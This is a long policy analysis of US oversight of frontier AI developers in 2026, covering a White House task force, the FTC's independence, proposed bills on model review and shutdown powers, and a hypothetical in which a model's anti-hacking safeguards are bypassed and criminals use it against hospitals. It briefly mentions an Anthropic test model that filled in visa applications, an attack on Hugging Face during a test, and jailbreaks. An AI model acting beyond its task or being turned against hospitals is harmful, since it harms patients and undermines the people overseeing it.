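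Arkansas's request goes furthest. TheWrap reports that the state wants a court to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has additional safeguards. A judge would have to decide what those safeguards are and whether an Arkansas court can control research in California. OpenAI could object that one state may not regulate conduct throughout the country, and that an order about marketing can stop deceptive marketing in Arkansas.

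The states can act without waiting for the FTC. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said of federal legislation, "We are not going to hold our breath." Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June. An FTC settlement would not normally end state cases, so OpenAI could face a federal order and several state judgments with different terms. The states can also press for a large settlement, as they did with Meta. According to Arab News, Meta agreed in August to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children on its platforms.

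## The White House task force of October 2026

On October 4, 2026, ten days before the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump announced a White House task force on AI and made the FTC's chairman one of its leaders. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, after the term he now prefers for AI. It appears to be the first body in which officials from several agencies each lead part of the oversight of AI developers. Biden had a White House council on AI, but its job was to coordinate agencies' work under his 2023 order.

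The force has no statutory basis and no legal power of its own. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces the post in which Trump told the force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the choice of leader but said nobody knew what authority the new role would have or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

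### Leaders, charter and deadline

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. He oversees the country's 18 intelligence agencies and had held the intelligence post for only two months. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes a career spent mostly in corporate law and financial regulation, including more than three years as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The three vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

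The White House has not published a full list of members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times) adds Defense Secretary Hegseth. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, take part from outside the government.

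The task force has 120 days to report. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts them from October 15, when the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, which makes the deadline February 12, 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it February 1.

POLITICO obtained the charter, and N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian news report, relays its contents. The force must report on

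- threats to civil liberties
- cybersecurity
- standards for advanced models
- the possible effects of too much regulation.

Wiles can extend the task force beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to another agency. Under the charter, AI laboratories are ultimately responsible for the risks their models amplify, and the government's role is to understand the changes and enforce existing law.

At its October 15 meeting, the task force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Gold lists three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". This is broader than the voluntary testing under the June order, which covers only cyberattacks. The task force does not appear to have published any findings or drafts by early December.

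### Who leads which task

The table compares the leaders' tasks with the powers they have in their regular jobs. It also includes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who shares one task with Clayton.

| Official | Task in the force | Power over AI developers in his regular job |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence | Chairs the force; leads work on the September accord with Cairncross | No regulatory power |
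| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Leads work on the accord with Clayton | No regulatory power |
| Andrew Ferguson, FTC chairman | Law enforcement and consumer protection | Can demand evidence and bring cases, with the commission's approval |
| Emil Michael, Pentagon technology chief | Incident reporting | Influence through military contracts |
| Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management | Vice chair | No regulatory power |

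#### Incident reporting

Michael is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Accounts of the charter differ on the force's scope. N1 describes a review of how laboratories now notify the government, while Hindustan Times reports that the force will also examine whether to make notification a legal duty. Such a duty would need authority from a new statute or an existing one such as the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting proposal.

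For now the task force relies on pressure. Its four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". Stan identifies the task force's first case as the Anthropic test model that filled in visa applications. The task force cannot fine a company for reporting late, but an agency with its own powers might investigate.

Anthropic has a particular reason to be wary of Michael's system, because the Pentagon has designated the company a supply chain risk and is fighting it in court. The Pentagon could use a report of a mistake to help defend that designation. Michael could reduce this problem by limiting what agencies may do with the reports, but no such limit is public.

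#### Law enforcement

Ferguson leads this work, but the FTC has no power to prosecute crimes. That power belongs to the Justice Department, which has set up its own task force. Attorney General Todd Blanche established it in an October 13 memorandum, and the department announced it on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the task force's duties, which include organizing criminal and civil cases involving AI, preventing conflicts between investigations and acting as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force.

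If the Justice task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI investigation and again before they file charges or settle. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* notes that they can skip the notice in urgent cases, such as an imminent threat to public safety. The memorandum does not bind the FTC, but the FTC and the task force may still need to work together, because the FTC generally has to give the Justice Department the chance to bring a case first when it wants civil penalties.

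#### Critical infrastructure

The task force's work on infrastructure covers financial services, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services. The charter singles out biosecurity and the water supply. In August, the administration started a program to protect vulnerable water plants after a series of cyberattacks, according to N1. CISA and the Treasury already had similar duties under the June order, so the task force may review work those agencies are already doing.

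### What the September accord asks of companies

Trump created the force five days after he and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for the companies to assess the risks of their models, maintain internal checks on what the models can do and how they behave, and accept outside reviews. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* identifies cyberattacks as one of the main concerns. The companies also agreed to discuss safety standards regularly, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*.

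Mint's *Trump's big AI move* quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding". It does not appear to be legally binding, because Congress did not pass it, no agency issued it as a rule, and nothing suggests that the companies received anything from the government in return for their promises, as a contract would require. A company could therefore cancel its outside review without breaking the law, though doing so might embarrass it. El Cronista adds that no published document gives the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

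Other laws could still give the promises some force. The FTC could bring a deception case, and a company that misled investors about its compliance could face a claim under securities law. The securities risk matters to Anthropic as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

In a CNBC interview on October 12, Kupor suggested a stronger arrangement, in which independent auditors could report to a company's board while the government could still check the results and take enforcement action. According to MeriTalk, he said the government would not simply take the companies' word that they had done the work. He did not say which agency would do the checking. Kupor and Clayton could not compel a company to hand over an audit, but Ferguson's agency, the FTC, could demand it in an investigation or a study.

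Clayton expects oversight to develop through talks with the industry. He has compared this with finance, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the companies they regulate. The comparison omits that banks negotiate knowing the Federal Reserve can limit their dividends or order them to change how they operate, while AI developers have no comparable regulator. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

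### Where this leaves Commerce and the NSC

The members named so far do not include the Commerce Department or BIS, and none of the tasks described above belongs to either. N1 reports that the force will work on its recommendations with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the FTC, but does not mention Commerce. The members come from across the government, so Commerce may have a seat that the press has not reported. Its absence would be a serious gap, because the force has to report on standards for advanced models and Commerce runs the center formerly called CAISI, which has tested such models since 2024.

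The administration may also need Commerce to pressure companies. The senior official cited by the Cato Institute said export controls were the likely response to a company that does not cooperate. But Clayton cannot issue a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, so he would have to persuade Commerce Secretary Lutnick to issue one or ask Trump to direct Lutnick to do so.

The National Security Advisor is not among the named members either. The task force does much of the work that NSC committees are meant to do, but it reports through Wiles. This continues a pattern from June, when Trump gave White House coordination of the testing framework to the National Cyber Director. The NSC still helps make policy toward foreign countries, including the November chip rule.

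Putting an intelligence official in charge also changes the usual division of labor. In the NSC process, the Director of National Intelligence normally tells policymakers what foreign governments are doing and lets them choose the policy. Clayton now has to assess the threat and coordinate the response. He can draw on classified intelligence about foreign hackers that most civilian officials never see. Outlook India, citing the Washington Post, reported that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

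Clayton's policy views could influence his agencies' assessments. He has said that "the risk of not being first is high", meaning that the United States must stay ahead in AI, and his agencies have to tell the President how close China is to catching up. Analysts who know his position may hesitate to report that the race matters less than he thinks, or that an American developer's carelessness is the greater danger. An independent National Security Advisor could question their assessments, but Trump did not clearly give the Advisor that role.

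### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the FTC's independence

Ferguson's place on the task force would have been more surprising when presidents treated the FTC as independent. Congress gave commissioners seven-year terms and limited each party to three of the five seats. The FTC Act lets the President remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that President Roosevelt could not dismiss a commissioner merely over a policy disagreement. The Court reasoned that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court, so Congress could protect it from the President's control.

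In March 2025, Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued, and a federal judge ordered her reinstatement in July.

The case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, raised the questions of whether Congress may limit the President's power to remove commissioners and whether a court may give a dismissed official her job back. The government argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, and that the modern FTC exercises such power when it investigates and sues companies. Slaughter relied on the 1935 decision and on Congress's long practice of creating agencies with similar protections.

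In September 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let Trump keep Slaughter out of office while it considered the case. At the hearing that December, most of the justices seemed inclined to side with him. The interim order alone changed how the commission worked. The commission now has two members, both Republicans, and Slaughter has not regained her seat. A commissioner who defied the White House on an AI case would have good reason to expect to be fired.

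Ferguson has not claimed that kind of independence. When Trump dismissed the Democrats, Ferguson said he had no doubt that the President had the authority. A month earlier, in Executive Order 14215, Trump had told independent agencies to coordinate their priorities with the White House and follow his and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. The White House therefore already had influence over the FTC before Ferguson joined the task force, but his membership gives it a regular meeting where it can use that influence on AI.

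### Ferguson's two roles

Ferguson leads an agency that is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. He also helps lead the task force, which is negotiating with both companies over safety practices and wants them to report their mistakes.

#### Why it could help

After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the FTC might look for harm to consumers, the FBI for a computer crime, and CISA for weaknesses that other attackers could use. Without coordination, the FTC could publish details of a flaw that CISA is still helping companies repair. The task force also puts Ferguson in regular contact with agencies that know frontier models better than the FTC does.

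Ferguson can tell the other leaders which promises would be legally enforceable. That could help Clayton's working group word the terms on outside audits. Supporters can also argue that voters should be able to hold the President responsible for the government's AI priorities, and that this is difficult when each agency sets its own.

#### Why it could compromise enforcement

A company under investigation cannot easily tell whether a request from the task force is voluntary. Suppose Clayton asks Anthropic to accept stricter reporting terms while Ferguson is deciding whether to bring a case against it. Anthropic may agree because it hopes for a lenient settlement, even if nobody offers one. The White House could then obtain concessions that consumer protection law does not require. Conversely, a company with good political connections might sign the accord and expect the FTC to drop its inquiry.

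The task force's purpose adds to the problem. Trump told it to keep the United States in the lead in AI, while the FTC has to decide whether a company broke the law. An FTC order that slowed OpenAI's tests might be good for consumers but unwelcome to the rest of the task force.

There is no public evidence that either has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the accord on September 29, and the FTC demanded documents from both 15 days later, so signing did not protect them from investigation. It is too early to know whether signing will affect how the cases end.

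The FTC Act provides some protection by restricting who may see documents that the commission obtains by subpoena. The commission can share them with other federal law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. Ferguson therefore could not simply pass Anthropic's records to Clayton's working group, but he would still know what was in them when the task force discussed the company.

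Ferguson could withdraw from decisions about the two companies, but on a commission of two, that would leave the other Republican to decide alone. The FTC could instead bring any case in federal court, where a judge rather than Ferguson would rule on the evidence. But he would still help decide whether to sue, whom to sue and what settlement terms to accept, the decisions in which a company would most fear pressure from the White House.

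The argument for coordination is strongest for technical help and urgent warnings. FTC staff could exchange much of this with the other agencies without their chairman joining negotiations with companies he is investigating. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a broader objection, faulting the task force for lacking a durable strategy authorized by Congress, Hindustan Times reports. Trump can change the task force's instructions at any time, and neither the companies nor the public has a legal right to enforce its charter.

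## Proposals for dividing the work by statute

Trahan, who faulted the task force for lacking authority from Congress, is a sponsor of one of several bills that would provide it. Most would require frontier developers to give the government evidence about their models, but they differ on which department would receive it and who could stop a release.

In an April 2024 framework, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King suggested giving oversight of extreme AI risks to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a coordinating body drawn from several agencies.

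### Review inside the Commerce Department

#### The Romney bill

In December 2024 the four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, chose Commerce. Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes the bill as based on their framework. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office under a new under secretary, whom the Senate would confirm. The office would have reviewed models trained with more than 10^26 operations in five steps:

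1. The office designs a test of whether a model increases chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.
2. The developer runs the test and sends the office the results, with notice that it wants to release the model.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
4. If the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks, the under secretary may prohibit the release and must explain why.
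5. The developer may ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each takes up to 90 days.

The bill would have made knowingly releasing a prohibited model punishable by up to 10 years in prison, but it did not expressly require a developer to wait for the review to end before releasing its model. Commerce would have had to add that requirement by regulation.

The test would compare what a model can do with what a person could do without any covered frontier model. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous ability by showing that a rival's covered model had it too, an argument Anthropic made about Fable 5 in June 2026.

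BIS would have helped write the reporting procedures and decide what chip sellers and cloud companies must ask their foreign customers. The bill did not name the FTC or the NSC, though the President could have added agencies to the group that coordinated with the office. It did not mention court appeals, but it did not exempt the office from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer could probably have sued. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

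#### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. It uses the same 10^26 threshold but does not require approval before release. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI over the previous three years:

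- Every developer above the compute threshold would publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents to Commerce.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire a private verifier, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

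A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, so the Secretary could restrict a model for 135 days before having to make a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington.

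Commerce would have found it harder to act against Anthropic under these terms. Secretary Lutnick would have had to state his reasons in writing and show that the bypass threatened harm on this scale. If the flaws were minor, as Anthropic says, he could not have shown that.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That seems to rule out another letter like the one in June, but Commerce could still send one by giving a different reason, such as diversion to a foreign military intelligence service. Congress would have to mention export controls explicitly to prevent this.

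The Attorney General and participating states would enforce the reporting and verification duties, and the summary gives the FTC and the NSC no role. As introduced, the bill would block new state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that, under a revised summary from Trahan on November 19, the bill would keep state laws with stronger protections and displace only weaker ones.

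#### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill. It resembles the FRONTIER Act, with outside evaluators, a 72-hour deadline and the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The main difference is that Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft bars every other department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

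Anthropic, the only company known to have received a letter restricting its models, has an obvious interest in this design, but others want a judge involved too. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that an administration with wide discretion could shut down models whose content it dislikes. A judge would take longer than a Commerce official, although courts can issue emergency orders within hours when the government has its evidence ready.

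The harm threshold may limit the government more than the judge would. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused enough damage to meet it. The draft covers foreseeable harm as well as past harm, so Commerce would have to persuade a judge with a forecast of such damage.

OpenAI has asked for national legislation in more general terms. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to act before it adjourned and called several proposals there "serious", according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI has been more specific about who should test models. Horizon reports that it argued for a civilian agency instead of the NSA and pressed the government to preserve CAISI's role.

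#### Other Commerce proposals

In September, senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the Secretary of Commerce ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further with a plan in which the Commerce Department's standards agency would write safety standards and independent auditors would check that developers meet them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

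Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies want the government, not the companies, to set the standards. Cantwell's plan meets that demand more fully than the FRONTIER Act, which would have Commerce set minimum requirements for safety frameworks but still let developers choose their own risk thresholds.

### Testing by the Energy Department

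The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing frontier models. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in a classified testing program, and the department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

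The Energy Department could not block a model for failing the tests. It would give the developer a report on the risks. Within 360 days of enactment, it would also recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress. The recommendation could include licenses or a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has no appeal procedure and does not name the NSC, BIS or the FTC.

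The national laboratories are the best argument for this design. Horizon notes that they have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, secure facilities, and specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They were also the first to host frontier models in classified settings. The argument is weaker for hacking, where the NSA has more experience. The department would also hold copies of many companies' weights, making it a very attractive target for spies.

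Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote a year later, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### A new agency or a shutdown power

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants a new federal agency, certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies, Gold reports. A new agency could combine testing, licensing and consumer protection, so a company would not have to deal with several bodies about the same failure. But it would take years to staff, and the departments and congressional committees that now share the subject would have to give up some of their power. Incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

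The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would make a narrower change. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order a company to slow or stop its system. Defying an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

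Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill would not clearly have covered that attack, which happened during a test and involved an unreleased model.

### Coordination from the White House

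The 2024 framework's other option, a coordinating body, is closest to present practice, in which the White House sets priorities and existing agencies enforce current law. None of the bills above would write this arrangement into statute.

To divide the work by statute, Congress would have to name a coordinator and say what happens when agencies disagree. The National Security Advisor is an awkward choice, because the Senate does not confirm the Advisor and presidents usually resist demands that their close advisers testify. The National Cyber Director would be easier for Congress to oversee, because Congress created the post and the Senate confirms the Director. Congress could also set deadlines for appeals between departments, similar to those for export licenses.

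This option needs no new regulator and would keep the NSC, BIS and the FTC in their present roles, with the same legal limits. A coordinator could make BIS and the FTC act together, but neither agency could require a test before release unless Congress also gave it that power.

| Proposal | Who receives information | Who tests | Who can stop a model | How a company can appeal | Place of the three bodies |
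|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill | New Commerce office | Developer, using the office's test | Under secretary, before release | Second review, then Secretary of Commerce | BIS helps; FTC and NSC not named |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce; audit reports also go to the Attorney General and some states | Developer, plus a private verifier at the largest companies | Secretary of Commerce, by temporary order | Hearing, then federal court | None named |
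| Anthropic's draft | Commerce | Developer and outside evaluators | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | In court | FTC and NSC could not suspend a model |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy | Energy | Nobody on the basis of test results | No procedure | None named |
| White House coordination | Existing agencies | Existing agencies, mostly by agreement | BIS, for foreign access | Depends on the agency | All keep their present powers |

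Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

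### Staff and money

BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global reports. The extra $179 million is nearly 18 times what CAISI receives in a year. The money would help BIS replace lost specialists and add to its fewer than 200 enforcement agents. But those agents trace shipments and question exporters, so BIS would still depend on CAISI to judge what a model can do.

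The FTC requested about $384 million for fiscal year 2026 and planned for about 1,100 employees. That budget and staff cover all its work, from mergers to telephone fraud, and most of the employees are lawyers, economists and investigators. The agency can compel a developer to hand over test results but would need outside experts to interpret them.

The NSC is much smaller, with fewer than 50 policy experts at its low point in 2025, and relies on the departments for technical advice. The offices that have taken over some of its work on AI are also stretched. Horizon wrote in June that the National Cyber Director had recently lost some AI staff and that CISA was on its third acting director. There appears to be no public count of the people at the NSC, BIS or the FTC who could evaluate a frontier model themselves.

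The Romney bill authorized $50 million for the new office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, which would have helped it match industry salaries. BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. If 15 developers each released four covered models a year and every review took the full 90 days, the office would have about 15 reviews open at a time. It would have three or four special hires per review, plus ordinary staff and people on loan from other agencies. The office could manage this workload if developers did most of the testing, but would struggle to repeat their tests independently.

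The FRONTIER Act shifts more of the work to private verifiers, but Commerce would still have to license and supervise them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the office's other tasks, which include reviewing confidential incident reports, updating the thresholds and advising on emergency orders. The office would have only 180 days to write three sets of regulations. There may also be too few verifiers that are both competent and independent of the industry, and the bill would have Congress's audit office report on that market every year.

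CAISI could supply some of the missing expertise, but Congress has not given it a permanent basis in law. The House Science Committee's (2026) text for another bill, H.R. 9363, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within the Department of Commerce. A President would then find it harder to close or bypass the center, though it would still need money and staff.

### One failure under present law

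Suppose an American company releases a model on a Monday and advertises that its safeguards block nearly all attempts to use it for hacking. A million people subscribe at $20 a month, 600,000 of them in the United States. On Thursday someone posts a way around the safeguards. By evening, criminals in several countries, including the United States, are using the model to break into hospital networks.

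#### The first day

The National Security Advisor could call the departments together and ask the NSA how serious the bypass was. Trump might give that job to the National Cyber Director or his task force instead. Whoever led the meeting could ask, but not order, the company to withdraw the model.

BIS could act that night by sending a letter requiring a license for foreign access. The legal objections to the June letter would apply again, but the government would have a stronger factual case. Rozenshtein wrote in June that a ban on all foreign access would need a finding that the model's safeguards were inadequate. In this case, the failure is public and criminals are already exploiting it. If the company could not separate foreign users from Americans, it would probably shut the model down for everyone.

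The FTC could open an investigation and warn the company to stop making the claim. It could also ask a federal court for an emergency order against the advertisement, but would first have to gather evidence that the claim was false. None of this would stop an attack already under way. The company could do more that day by closing accounts and repairing the safeguard, while CISA and the FBI helped the hospitals.

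#### The first month

BIS would negotiate the conditions for lifting the license requirement and rely on CAISI to test the repair. The FTC would demand the company's test records, marketing plans and internal warnings. The NSC could try to keep the agencies' requests consistent if the White House gave it that role.

Much of this work would overlap. Commerce and the FTC would both want to know when the company learned of the weakness, how it had tested the safeguard and whether the repair worked. The company might have to answer twice, under different deadlines and secrecy rules. One agency could also accept a repair that the other considered inadequate.

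The agencies would disagree more seriously about what to tell the public. The FTC would want customers to know that the advertised protection had failed, because a company that leaves the claim in place continues to mislead them. Commerce and the NSA would want to hide the details until the company had fixed the problem. The company could satisfy all three by withdrawing the claim and announcing that the safeguard had failed, without explaining how. This would not work if officials wanted to hide the failure itself, for instance to watch how foreign hackers use it. No current law determines which agency should prevail, so the White House would have to decide.

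If the company instead shut the model down, its American subscribers would pay $12 million for a month in which they could not use it. If the company kept the money, the FTC could bring a case against it for charging for a service it did not provide. It could obey both agencies by refunding its customers, but it would then bear the cost of a restriction that Commerce had aimed at foreigners. Businesses that had built the model into their products could lose much more than their subscription fees.

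#### The first year

BIS could write a public rule for similar models and penalize the company for violating the letter. It probably could not penalize the original release, because the company did not need a license that Monday. The FTC might obtain a settlement that required better testing, outside assessments and evidence for future claims, but probably not a fine. A contested case would take more than a year. The NSC could prepare a new presidential memorandum for the agencies.

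The company might end the year with one set of commitments to the Commerce Department and another in an FTC order. Both could require it to monitor misuse and report incidents, but with different definitions and penalties. If a later fix met one standard but not the other, the company would have to negotiate with both agencies again.

#### Harms that none of the three could prevent

The NSC, BIS and the FTC could not have required a test before Monday's release. On Thursday, none of them could cut off an American criminal using the model against an American hospital. The BIS letter would cover foreign users, so it would stop that attack only if the company chose to close the model to everyone. The FTC might get a court order after the damage was done, but the order would not give patients whose treatment was delayed a quick way to get compensation.

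The three bodies would have even less power if the company had made no safety claims or used the model only in its own laboratory. Without the claims, the FTC would have no deception case. If the model stayed in the laboratory, BIS could restrict little beyond foreign engineers' access to controlled technology, and no subscriber would have a complaint.

The proposed laws would fill some of these gaps. Under the Romney bill, Commerce could have blocked the model before release if the tests had revealed the weakness. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could have found the weakness but could not have stopped the release. The Kill Switch Act might not apply, because it requires the company to have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and this model is four days old. The act could apply if Homeland Security treated the model as a new version of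 an older system.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model for American users as well, but the "single incident" requirement could prevent this. If criminals carried out 200 separate attacks that cost $10 million each, the total damage would be $2 billion, yet each attack would cause only 1 percent of the damage the bill requires. The Secretary would have to argue that the bypass made the attacks a single incident, or that a much larger attack was imminent.

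If the company had already published the model's weights, officials could use a valid order to stop it from distributing more copies, but anyone who had downloaded the weights and had enough chips could keep using the model.
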